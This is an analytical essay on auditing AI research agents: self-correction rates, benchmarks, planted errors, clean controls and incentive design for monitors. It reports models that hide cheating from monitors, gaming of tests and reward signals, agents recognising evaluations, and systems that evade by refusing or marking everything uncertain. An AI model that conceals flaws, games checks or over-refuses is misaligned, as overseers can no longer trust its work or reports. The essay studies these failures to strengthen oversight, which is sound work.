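Even slight harm to reputation can make it better for researchers to stay silent about flaws in their own work. By a rough estimate from duplicated images, journals had retracted only about 2% of the articles that deserved it. At that rate, a researcher who reports a flaw accepts certain harm to avoid a penalty that has a one in fifty chance of happening. For someone who cares only about reputation, reporting is worthwhile if it does less than a fiftieth of the harm the penalty would.

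A withdrawn claim can also stay in use. *Self-correction in science* reports that retraction cut a paper's citations by more than half in the following years, but retracted papers were still cited about twice a year. AI projects have the same problem if later agents build on a result before it is withdrawn, so a correction should include a search for work that depends on the faulty claim.

### When the rate becomes a target

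An overseer who sees a high self-correction rate as a sign of vigilance might reward agents for it. No experiment seems to have rewarded research agents by the number of claims they downgraded, so we can only reason about the likely effects.

If downgrades earned credit, agents might claim too much and then retreat. Suppose an agent has proved a theorem for even numbers only. If it claims just that, it has nothing to correct. But if it first claims the theorem for all whole numbers and restricts the claim after the auditor objects, it ends with the same theorem and earns credit for a downgrade. Announcing results early and correcting them within hours, as agents did in the 936-agent society, would also earn more credit than checking first.

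It would be hard to prove that an agent was making broad claims on purpose so that it could retreat from them later, because an honest agent's log could contain the same sequence. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents began with more marketable claims and abandoned them as the evidence came in, although the agents weren't rewarded for retreating. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented evidence to support a better story.

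Auditors can also distort the rate if they earn credit for each downgrade, because they then have a reason to object to sound results. A model's false-downgrade rate can easily rise, as it already has under stricter prompts.

Punishing downgrades creates the opposite problem. An agent that knows of a flaw might leave it out of its report, or describe the change as vaguely as many retraction notices do. It might also abandon flawed drafts before they count as audited results. The project's self-correction rate would fall even though its research had not improved.

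There is some experimental evidence for concealment, though not from research audits. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers penalized a model whenever a second model caught it cheating. With prolonged training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its written reasoning.

Hochberg contributes a mathematical model of when such penalties backfire. An agent can work honestly, cheat openly, conceal its cheating, or report that a task cannot be solved. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1 unless a monitor detects it, and the monitor catches 80% of open cheating but only 30% of concealed cheating. Concealment then raises the chance of keeping the reward by 50 percentage points, so the agent does better by concealing its cheating if the extra effort lowers its payoff by less than 0.5. On a task with no honest solution, the agent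 will prefer concealed cheating to reporting that the task cannot be solved, unless the monitor catches nearly all concealed cheating or cheating takes a lot of effort. A larger penalty for detected cheating makes concealment even more attractive relative to open cheating.

Hochberg's model applies only partly to research errors, because an agent cannot hide a mistake it has not noticed. Penalties should mainly suppress reports of known flaws. They could also discourage agents from looking for flaws in their own work, but the model does not cover that.

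### Paying for honest reports

Hochberg finds that paying for reports that a task is unsolvable can make honesty more attractive than concealed cheating, if the payment is large enough and someone checks some of the reports to deter false ones. An overseer could likewise pay a research agent for reporting its own error, but less than it would have earned by getting the result right the first time.

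Suppose a result that is right from the start earns 1 point and a result the agent corrects itself earns 0.7. An agent that plants an error to correct it later then earns 0.3 points less than if it had been right from the start. If the agent keeps quiet about a known flaw, it earns 1 point unless outsiders find the flaw, in which case it gets a penalty instead. If outsiders find 10% of such flaws, reporting them earns more on average when the penalty is above 2 points. If they find only 2%, the penalty has to be above 14 points.

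Judging by these numbers, which are only illustrative, better outside checks seem preferable to large fines. In Hochberg's model, large fines give agents more reason to hide their actions, which would make outside checks less effective. The scheme also requires each claim to be final before the audit begins. Otherwise an agent could call its overclaim a preliminary draft and avoid losing the 0.3 points.

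After its agents carried out a cyberattack in July 2026, OpenAI began expanding its graders to also give a model credit for recognizing that a task is broken, asking what the task means or stopping without causing harm, according to Hochberg. OpenAI also leaves training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a sample, because penalizing flagged samples could teach models to hide misalignment.

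An honest alternative to reward hacking probably matters most when the task itself is faulty. In the benchmark behind the July attack, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) cites a similar pattern in coding, where agents exploited tests mainly on problems whose tests or data were defective. It examines whether a channel for reporting such defects adds anything to ordinary monitoring.

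Reporting a broken test is easier than admitting that one's own result is wrong, because the broken test is someone else's fault. A more relevant experiment would give the same agents the same research tasks under three rules: no reward for corrections, a reward for every downgrade, and a reward for self-reported errors that is smaller than the reward for being right the first time. Independent experts would have to check both the first claims and the final ones. If the agents rewarded for every downgrade made broader first claims and ended with no fewer errors, the reward would explain their higher self-correction rate.

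## Benchmarks proposed for self-correcting research systems

Several benchmarks test some of the steps between an agent's first claim and its final one. CRED and SoundnessBench cover only the steps up to the auditor's verdict. Others try to cover more by scoring what a whole system finally accepts or by recording how an agent changes a claim after criticism.

### Propose, Critique, Falsify

*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, tests whether a team of agents that criticizes claims and tries to refute them accepts fewer false ones. The claims come from biomedical statements, synthetic statistical experiments, and judgments about whether an idea is new. The agents can label each claim valid, invalid, or uncertain.

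The benchmark's score is the false discovery rate, which is the number of false claims called valid divided by all claims called valid. This is the same as the remaining error, the quantity an overseer most wants to know. The benchmark does not separate it into the flawed share, the catch rate and the false-downgrade rate.

The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4. Agents using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 became too cautious and fell back on "uncertain". In many conditions they called no claim valid, so the false discovery rate had a denominator of zero and was undefined. GPT-5.4 instead called nearly every claim valid and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. The false discovery rate rose for all five models when they repeatedly refined their own work.

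Current models may behave differently from GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) and GPT-5.4 (early 2026), but the problems with the score don't depend on the model.

The score depends on the proportion of claims that are false. If GPT-5.4 accepted nearly everything and 75% of what it accepted was false, then about 75% of the claims used to calculate that figure must have been false. A program that printed "valid" every time would have scored about the same. Precision also depends on this proportion. Queen and colleagues corrupted 25 of every 50 claims they gave their auditors. An auditor with 96.5% precision and recall on those claims would have a precision of only about 75% if one claim in ten were corrupted.

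GPT-5.4's leniency may also owe something to its instructions, since the same model rejected every proposal in SoundnessBench under a strict prompt.

The result on self-refinement is hard to interpret without the underlying counts. Suppose 40 true and 10 false claims pass before refinement, a false discovery rate of 20%. If refinement makes false claims more persuasive, so that 20 of them pass along with the same 40 true claims, the rate rises to 33%. But if refinement makes the agents stricter, so that only 20 true and 8 false claims pass, the rate also rises, to 29%, even though fewer false claims pass.

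The researchers conclude that better pipeline design alone cannot remove these biases. That seems too strong, because a pipeline's designer can also decide what happens to an uncertain claim, such as whether it goes to an expert.

### How to count "uncertain"

The table shows five invented systems, each judging 60 sound and 40 flawed claims. The last column gives a penalty of one point for each wrong verdict and a quarter of a point for each "uncertain", to account for an expert's time.

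| System | Sound claims passed | Flawed claims passed | Rejected | Uncertain | False discovery rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides every claim | 54 | 8 | 38 | 0 | 13% | 14 |
| Uncertain about hard claims | 50 | 3 | 25 | 22 | 6% | 8.5 |
| Uncertain about all but one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 0% | 24.75 |
| Always uncertain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | Undefined | 25 |
| Passes everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 40 |

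The system with the best false discovery rate passes one sound claim and marks the other 99 uncertain. The always-uncertain system differs on only one claim but has no score, because it passes none. If the benchmark dropped undefined scores from its averages, it would leave out the most evasive systems, and if it set them to zero, those systems would tie for first place. The cost column ranks both of these systems near the bottom and favors the system that is uncertain only about hard claims.

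The right penalty for "uncertain" depends on the project. If it were below 0.14 points, the always-uncertain system would beat the one that decides every claim. This is reasonable, because a penalty that low would mean expert review takes so little effort that experts might as well check everything. The two kinds of wrong verdict can also have different penalties. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, point out that an unsupported scientific conclusion can do more harm than abstaining. Their system breaks each claim into minimal conditions and checks each condition against the evidence, which could give an expert a more useful starting point than "uncertain" alone.

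*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) sets out the general approach, which is to measure a system that may decline to decide by its coverage (the share of cases it decides) and its error rate on those cases. In the table, the system that is uncertain about hard claims has a coverage of 78% and an error rate of 4%. If someone else decides the remaining cases, the fair test is the combined performance of the system and that other decision maker. A fixed penalty for each undecided case is the special case in which the other decision maker's expected loss is always the same.

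Sometimes "uncertain" is the correct answer, and a benchmark should include such cases. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning from patient records, allows two definite verdicts and two indeterminate ones, for missing data and for medical ambiguity. It reports how often a system gives a definite verdict when the right answer is indeterminate, and how often it gives an indeterminate verdict when the right answer is definite. It counts a missing or unreadable verdict as wrong, so a system gains nothing by failing to answer.

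These choices also affect the self-correction rate. Marking a claim as unsupported is a downgrade, so a project that recorded every "uncertain" verdict as unsupported would report a D of 100% in the conditions where *Propose, Critique, Falsify* had no score. If it counted only rejections, it could report a far lower D from the same verdicts.

### DISCERN: data, analysis and revision

*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 203 tasks built from public life sciences datasets. The tasks have three levels: checking data, checking an analysis, and proposing a hypothesis and defending it against reviewers. The eight ranked models include GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the results are much more current than those of *Propose, Critique, Falsify*.

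At the first level, an agent receives a dataset that either contains a planted defect, such as contamination, or is a clean control. The instructions are the same in both cases. The agent earns some credit for noticing a defect and more for diagnosing it and acting on it. If the dataset is clean, the agent earns full credit only by accepting it.

The agents accepted the clean data in 19 of 64 trials (30%). If failing to accept it counts as a downgrade, F was 70%. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, accepted it in one of eight trials (95% interval 2% to 47%), and Claude Opus 5 accepted it in five of eight (31% to 86%). The intervals are wide because each agent had only eight of these trials. The datasets are real, so an agent may occasionally have objected to a genuine fault that the researchers didn't know about.

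The second level includes tools that fail without an error message. In one task, the agent must find the regions of a genome that carry a certain chemical mark, which typically covers broad stretches. By default, the software looks for narrow peaks, so it breaks up the broad regions and underestimates their total length. It still runs normally and returns a result that looks complete. The score is the average of four grades, for the correctness of the results, recognition of the problem, the choice of method, and whether the conclusion reflects the limits of the analysis.

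Because these grades are separate, Huang and colleagues could measure how often an agent recognizes a problem without fully adjusting its conclusion. Agents got full credit for recognizing the problem in 425 trials, but in 126 of those (30%) they got only half credit for the conclusion. The share ranged from 19% for Claude Opus 5 to 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is some of the best evidence available on whether agents change a claim after recognizing an objection to it, although here the agent finds the problem itself instead of hearing about it from an auditor.

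At the third level, the agent states what it expects and then receives a file of evidence. Only cases where the evidence conflicts with that expectation count towards the score. If the agent proposes a hypothesis, three other models criticize it over three rounds, and the agent can rebut them or revise the hypothesis. A language model then grades the outcome for fidelity to the evidence, reasoning and novelty, and the researchers check each response.

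DeepSeek conceded at least one point in 42% of the cases where it had proposed a hypothesis, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 6%. Huang and colleagues caution that these rates don't show whose revisions were better. DeepSeek revised well in one case where reviewers pointed out that two signals measured around the same gene might not overlap, because one measurement covered a much broader region. It narrowed its claim about the mechanism, proposed experiments to test for the overlap, and scored 95.7 out of 100 on that task.

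DISCERN gives partial credit to an agent that justifies its decision not to propose a hypothesis. This avoids an undefined score, but it may be too generous. GPT-6 Astra declined in 19 eligible tasks and proposed only one hypothesis, yet it had the highest third-level score of the ranked models, 72.8. An agent that declines isn't graded on novelty, so it skips the hardest part of the test; 47% of the hypotheses that agents did submit received no credit for novelty. The researchers report separately how often each model proposed a hypothesis, and the third-level scores are hard to interpret without those figures.

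The researchers treated outright refusals more strictly. Claude Fable 5 answered only two of the 22 third-level tasks. Its average of 76.1 on those two would have put it first, so they excluded it from the ranking. They also calculated that if Claude Opus 5 took over every task Claude Fable 5 refused, the pair would have scored 74.9, slightly below the 75.6 of Claude Opus 5 alone. This scores the combined system, as the fact-checking study recommends.

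DISCERN's three levels are separate tests. An agent that misses contamination at the first level doesn't have to build on that mistake at the third, because it receives a new file of reliable analyses. DISCERN therefore measures detection, false alarms and revision, but not how an agent's own early error affects the rest of a project.

### When the evidence goes but the conclusion stands

After an auditor rejects a piece of evidence, the conclusion may still hold for other reasons. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested whether models can tell when it does. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement about priority and ask again. The answer should stay the same if B also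 has the highest score and change otherwise.

Ten open-weight models all answered the first question correctly. After some of the evidence was withdrawn, they were right 93% of the time when the answer should change but only 47% of the time when it should stay the same, often dropping the conclusion along with the evidence. Writing out brief reasoning first raised their accuracy in the cases where the answer should stay the same to 75%. In a separate test with five of the models, telling them to review the remaining evidence helped by only about three percentage points on average across four kinds of task. Training on examples helped much more, but mostly on the kind of task the model had trained on.

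The pattern was similar in two tests of logical inference. In a test of tracking changing facts, models that answered without reasoning did slightly worse when the answer should change. The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the figures shouldn't be applied directly to current research agents.

Unlike most of the others, this test measures the change to the claim in both directions. It penalizes a model for abandoning a conclusion that still holds, an error that would otherwise raise a project's self-correction rate and might look like caution. Declaring the 81 withdrawn optimization bounds false would have been a related mistake.

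### Self-Correction Bench and models before reasoning

An older benchmark examined whether models notice errors in their own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the model's own unfinished answer or in the user's message. For example, the text might give the sum of one and one as three. If the model corrects the user's version but continues from its own, it evidently knows enough to fix the error. Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and defines it as:

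blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

The average blind spot was 64.5% in 14 open models that did not use extended reasoning, meaning that they usually failed to correct errors in their own text that they could correct in the user's. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show someone noticing a mistake halfway through. Training one small model on about 5,300 examples that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

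Reasoning models, which write out and revise their thinking before they answer, had a small blind spot or even a negative one, meaning that they did slightly better with errors in their own text than with errors in the user's. There were exceptions, including a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 that reached the right answer 91% of the time after a simple error by the user but only 46% after its own, a blind spot of 49%. Today's research agents generally run on reasoning models, so the 64.5% is now mostly of historical interest. It's hard to repeat the test on the leading closed models because most don't let a researcher write the beginning of their answer.

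The planted errors also exaggerate how much a change of speaker helps. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. An auditor told to look for faults would presumably catch more, but this result suggests that giving the work to a fresh copy of the same model, as many projects do, removes only part of the problem. *Self-Correction Bench* provides evidence about the catch rate when a model audits itself, but does not measure false downgrades.

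### A score for the use of retracted papers

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a retraction-aware score for AI systems that rely on published research:

R = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

Suppose an agent's paper supports its claims with 50 citations, two of them to retracted studies, and doesn't warn readers about the retractions. R is 1 − 2/50, or 0.96. If the paper also mentions a retracted study as an example of fraud, that citation doesn't count against it. When a paper has no supporting citations, the formula divides by one instead of zero, so an agent can get a perfect R of 1 by citing nothing.

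Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature may often score about 0.998 without checking for retractions, because retracted papers are rare. The score is more informative on topics with many retractions. In one study that Chauhan cites, GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns, and none of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. In another, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers. These are old models, and a current agent that can look up a paper's status might do much better.

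The score also weights all supporting citations equally. An agent loses 0.02 whether a retracted study supports a passing remark or the paper's main conclusion.

R measures how a system uses sources that other people have withdrawn, not how it corrects its own results, so an agent could have a perfect R and never withdraw one of its own false claims. A project could adapt the formula by counting citations to its own withdrawn results, which would show whether later agents were still building on them.

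### Claim, audit and revision in one test

Some newer tools record more of the sequence. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a formal language for research papers in which a program determines the status of each claim after submission, review and rebuttal. In one example, reviewers challenge a paper's performance claim, and the rebuttal restores it. A second claim, about a measurement, is conceded. A third initially lacks required variance data, which the rebuttal supplies. Someone could calculate D directly from such a record. In this example, one of the three claims ends up downgraded. However, the program determines each status from the support and objections that people or agents enter, so it can't verify that the data they cite are real.

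*ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) includes a procedure that would produce useful records for a self-correction benchmark. A reviewing model periodically rewrites the agent's summary and lists up to five earlier beliefs that later evidence contradicted, along with that evidence. In a separate procedure, each candidate explanation comes with a next step and a predicted result, so that a different result would refute the explanation.

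Agents seldom test their own findings unprompted. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-ended discovery. They earned 78% to 81% of the marks for keeping evidence that others could audit, but they rarely checked whether their analysis would also find an effect in data that contained none, or stated what would prove them wrong. Their marks for validating a finding on separate data were near zero, partly because some tasks supplied no natural second dataset.

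*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates a system that diagnoses its own failed experiments and tries again. The system got failed experiments working and obtained real measurements, but its papers still fell short of a strict conference standard. The evaluation tests whether a system can repair a failed run, which is easier to notice than a run that finishes but gives a misleading answer.

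In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that every claim should come with the best attempt to refute it. They gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. The agent told to find that people with more vitamin D were less depressed reported a drop of 0.045 points on a depression scale for every 10 units of vitamin D. The agent told to find no relationship reported an estimate close to zero.

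Fa and Culjak present the two results as conflicting, but the results are in different units. Converted to the second agent's units, the first result is a drop of 0.0045 points per unit. The second agent's 95% interval runs from a drop of 0.0050 to a rise of 0.0060 per unit, so it includes the first agent's estimate. A good auditor should therefore object to a conclusion that no relationship exists, but should not treat the second analysis as refuting the first. A benchmark that scored only whether the auditor objected would not test for this distinction.

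None of these benchmarks starts with errors that a research system made on its own, follows them through audit and revision, and has independent experts grade both the first and final claims. DISCERN comes closest, but it reports how often agents conceded and how their final hypotheses scored, not how much each hypothesis improved. It also uses the same three models as reviewers throughout, so it can't show whether an agent's errors would be more likely to pass review by a copy of itself. None of the benchmarks deliberately mixes false objections with valid ones to test whether the producer can tell them apart.

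The most important missing test for an overseer would run many research systems on the same problems, calculate each system's self-correction rate (D), and have experts measure the error remaining in what each one released. Until someone does this, nobody knows whether systems with a higher rate release fewer flawed results, more, or about the same number.

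## Measuring the auditor with planted errors, clean controls and repeat audits

An overseer can measure a project's auditor during the project, without waiting for better benchmarks. The overseer can slip results whose status is known into the auditor's queue, and can have experts or a second auditor recheck some of the first auditor's verdicts. Each method can make an auditor look better than it is, but for different reasons, so it helps to combine them.

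### Planted errors

To estimate the catch rate, S, the overseer copies some results, puts one serious flaw into each copy, and mixes the copies into the auditor's ordinary work. If the auditor catches 40 of 50 planted errors, S is 40/50, or 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. Over that range, a project that downgrades 12% of its results and never downgrades a sound one could have a remaining error of 1.7% to 6.7%. The overseer must also leave the copies out of the self-correction rate, and delete them afterwards so that the project doesn't release a planted error.

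Easy planted errors make any auditor look good. Litvak's first set was so basic that the models caught nearly everything, and the final set includes deletions as well as false statements. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated. Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. Litvak removed another paper's preregistration details and its statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged either omission. An overseer who planted only false statements would not have learned that the systems miss some deletions.

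Researchers can also vary how hard the planted errors are to find. Zubeldia and colleagues planted each type of error at three levels of severity. In mathematics, the errors ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to an equation with impossible units. Detection generally rose with severity, and three of the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Catch rates by severity are more useful than one average because an overseer can use the rate for the errors most like the project's own mistakes.

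Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested a review system on planted and natural errors. It caught more than 70% of the contradictions they had planted in papers' main claims. On papers that authors had withdrawn because of an error, it identified the exact error in 16% of cases and a similar problem in 26%. The planted errors were probably easier to find, and human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit smoothly into the surrounding text. The withdrawn papers were also mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was built for machine learning papers, so the gap doesn't only reflect how difficult the errors were to find.

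Planted errors are probably best modeled on mistakes that the project's own agents have made. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) studied the numbers that writing agents add to papers and found that the errors were usually small and plausible. One agent reported 48 episodes out of 200 as 48 percentage points instead of 24, and another rounded −3.05% to −3.0%. The study's own planted errors included some that made a paper's method look better, since an agent trying to get a good review has a reason to keep them. *FLAWS* (2025) describes a way to plant more serious errors, in which a language model lists a paper's key claims and then alters the text to undermine one of them.

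### Plants that look like tests

The measured catch rate will also be too high if the auditor can tell when errors have been planted and tries harder in those cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that leading models, when asked, can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance.

Models that recognize a test do not always change their behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But it mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

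The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures this awareness in two ways that an overseer could also use: searching the auditor's logs for remarks about being tested, and asking the model directly. An overseer could give a fresh copy of the auditor a mix of planted flaws and natural flaws confirmed by experts, and ask which were planted. If the copy does much better than chance, the planted flaws need rewriting. If it does no better than chance, that is weaker evidence that the planted flaws look natural, because a colluding model could pretend not to know.

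### Clean controls

Clean controls, which are results known to be sound, give the false-downgrade rate, F, in the same way. If the auditor downgrades 3 of 60, F is 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 14%.

An overseer knows that a planted error is wrong, but results that are certainly sound are harder to find, because a result that looks sound may contain a flaw nobody has noticed. Published papers are therefore poor controls. The human researchers in *To Err Is Human* confirmed several mistakes per paper on average, although they sampled only papers in which the AI checker had flagged a potentially substantive mistake.

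Hidden flaws in the controls raise the measured F of an auditor that catches them. Suppose an auditor has a true F of 5% and catches 80% of flaws, and a tenth of the supposedly clean controls are flawed. It will downgrade 5% of the sound controls and 80% of the flawed ones, so its measured F will be 12.5%. An expert should therefore read each objection to a control before counting it as a false alarm.

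Zubeldia and colleagues similarly used computer programs and panels of language models to judge the objections that reviewers raised to unaltered papers. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. These are shares of objections, so they can't be used as F. If an auditor raises 20 objections to each sound paper, and each objection has an independent 5% chance of being false, it will raise at least one false objection to about 64% of those papers.

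Good clean controls include calculations that someone has independently repeated and formal proofs whose statements an expert has compared with the paper. But results that are easy to verify are probably simpler and better documented than most, so the auditor may raise more false alarms in its ordinary work than on the controls.

### Expert checks of accepted results

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. This estimates the remaining error rate directly, by dividing flawed results by results checked, and it measures naturally occurring flaws rather than planted ones. But small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If experts check 60 accepted results and find no flaws, the remaining error rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the 3/n rule of thumb.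 To lower that limit to 1%, they would need to check 300 results and find no flaws.

The limit also assumes that experts catch every flaw. If they caught only a third, about the best human reviewers did in the trials Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, the remaining error could be as high as about 15% even after finding none in 60. Experts with the code and enough time should do better, and an overseer can measure how much better by planting errors in their sample too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that an AI judge's error rates against imperfect human labels measure agreement with the humans, not correctness. These rates can be corrected if the humans' own error rates are known and the humans and the judge make mistakes independently.

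Nguyen and Bagci's study included an audit of this kind, covering 300 numbers drawn at random from those the agents had added or changed. Two models audited each number and agreed that 13 were wrong, about 4%. People then recomputed 122 of the 300, including 76 that had passed every automated check, and found no errors in those 76. This still allows an error rate of up to about 4% among such numbers. People did find two errors that both models had missed, although a program that reran the writing agents' calculations had flagged them.

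Experts should reach their verdicts before seeing anyone else's reasoning. In an earlier audit by Nguyen and Bagci, the auditor could read the code the writing agent had supplied to justify each number. When they repeated the audit without the code, the two audits disagreed on 17 of the 40 errors reported in the first. In about 10 of those cases, the code had misled the first auditor by calculating a slightly different quantity from the one in the text.

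Measuring S and F once and reusing them in place of regular expert checks is risky, as Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) show in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*. They cite an analysis of three AI judges that assessed whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected every agent's score with the same two error rates. The corrected scores were off by up to about 25 percentage points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random human audits, the average error stayed below 0.3 points for every agent. They recommend such audits as the default when there is money for them.

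The audit can still concentrate on risky results if each result has a known chance of selection. Suppose experts check a random half of a project's theoretical results and a random tenth of the others. Counting each flaw they find in the first group as 2 and each flaw in the second as 10 gives an unbiased estimate of the total number of flaws, as long as the experts recognize every flaw in the results they check.

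The overseer should also fix the sample size in advance. In 200 simulated audits, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every item, up to 3,000 items. The interval contained the true value at every step in only 54% of the audits, so an overseer who keeps checking until the interval looks good will often be wrong. Intervals designed for repeated checking contained the true value at every step in 99.5% of the audits, but they were wider.

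### Flaws that neither of two audits can find

Two auditors who check the same results can help estimate how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use the same idea to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, then see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If one audit finds n1 flaws, another finds n2, and m flaws appear in both lists, the estimated total is:

total flaws = n1 × n2 / m

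The reasoning is that the second audit's list works as a test of the first. If the first audit found 24 of the second's 30 flaws, its catch rate seems to be 80%. If it found 40 flaws altogether, the total number of flaws should be 40 / 0.8, or 50.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how Eick and colleagues applied the method to software inspection, treating the defects each inspector found as one catch. They used it on 13 review sessions, but nobody knew the true number of defects, so they could not check whether the estimates were right. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents whose logs are incomplete.

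The method can badly underestimate the number of flaws, and the error can be undetectable from the counts. Suppose there are 100 flaws, 50 of which neither auditor can recognize. Of the other 50, the first auditor catches 80% and the second 60%, independently. They find 40 and 30 flaws, with 24 in common. The formula gives a total of 50, half the true number. Together the auditors have found 46 different flaws, so the overseer would believe that four remain when there are 54.

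Auditors built from language models are likely to have such blind spots. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong about the same 51 items, so comparing any two models' judgments of whether an answer was right would not have revealed these errors. Adding more auditors of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but not more accurate.

False alarms raise the estimate instead. In ecology, a mistake in reading an animal's DNA creates a "ghost", an animal that nobody can catch again, and this raises the estimated population. If each auditor in the example also raised 10 false alarms that the other did not, the lists would have 50 and 40 entries, still with 24 in common, and the estimate would be 83. This is closer to the truth, but only because the two errors partly cancel. Someone should confirm each objection before it enters the formula.

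The method works best when the two audits look for flaws in different ways. Of the 16 wrong numbers that people found in Nguyen and Bagci's sample, the program that reran calculations caught 14, and an audit by Claude Opus 5.5 caught 12. Together they caught all 16, so 10 were on both lists, and the formula gives an estimate of 16.8. However, people recomputed every number that a check had flagged but only some of those that passed every check, so both the count of 16 and the estimate of 16.8 could leave out errors that every check missed.

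### Two tests and two populations

The formula above assumes that the auditors raise no false alarms. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the rates of false alarms and misses for two medical tests when no perfect test exists. Researchers give both tests to two groups with different disease rates. The six unknowns are the share of each group that is ill and the two error rates of each test. The results supply three independent counts for each group, just enough to solve for the six unknowns.

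Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second had the disease, and that one test missed 3.4% of cases and the other 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% respectively. The method assumes that the tests make independent mistakes, which Hui and Walter thought reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two skin tests could easily make the same mistakes, so the close match is reassuring.

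An AI project could have two auditors check a batch of first drafts and a batch of revised results, which should contain fewer flaws. The *epi.ssdxtest* function in the free software package epiR calculates how many results this would need. The method assumes that each auditor has the same error rates in both batches, but flaws that survive revision are probably harder to catch. It also can't detect flaws that neither auditor recognizes, because it counts them as sound results.

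### Giving the auditor a reason to look

Planted errors can also motivate an auditor. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) studied how an employer can get a monitor to do work that takes effort when only the monitor knows whether they did it. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott compare the problem of verifying AI verifiers to this problem in economics.

Rahman's 2010 working paper gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. If Ann pays Bob a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without looking, and a bonus for reporting no mismatch has the same problem. A fixed wage removes his reason to lie but gives him no reason to count the money. In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports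 none. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is until he counts.

In Rahman's more general version, an employer secretly tells a worker to slack off some of the time, and the monitor has to report whether the worker worked. Suppose checking takes effort worth $1 to the monitor, and the worker is told to slack off 10% of the time. The employer pays $1.11 for a correct report of work and $10 for a correct report of slacking. A monitor who checks earns $2 on average. One who always reports work without checking earns $1 but saves $1 of effort, so the two do equally well, and slightly higher payments make checking better. If the worker were told to slack off only 1% of the time, the employer would have to pay $100 for a correct report of slacking.

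An overseer could reward an auditing agent during training for catching planted errors and passing clean controls. If plants are rare, the reward for catching one has to be much larger than the reward for correctly passing a control. Otherwise, an agent that approves everything will earn nearly as much reward as one that checks. Airport security agencies similarly add images of bombs to the screens that inspectors watch.

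Rahman acknowledges that the scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor about the secret orders, so a separate program should plant the errors after the producing agent has finished, and that agent and the auditor should not share memory. The auditor may also become good at finding planted errors and little else, so the overseer needs expert checks of natural flaws that are not used to train the auditor.

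Adding another AI agent to monitor the auditor may not help. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) analyzes chains of self-interested monitors in which each can make a corrupt deal with the next to avoid punishment. If rewards and punishments are limited, no such chain works. Strulovici assumes that no monitor has ethical motives, so the result doesn't rule out a chain that ends with a trustworthy person.

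### An audit plan for 1,000 results

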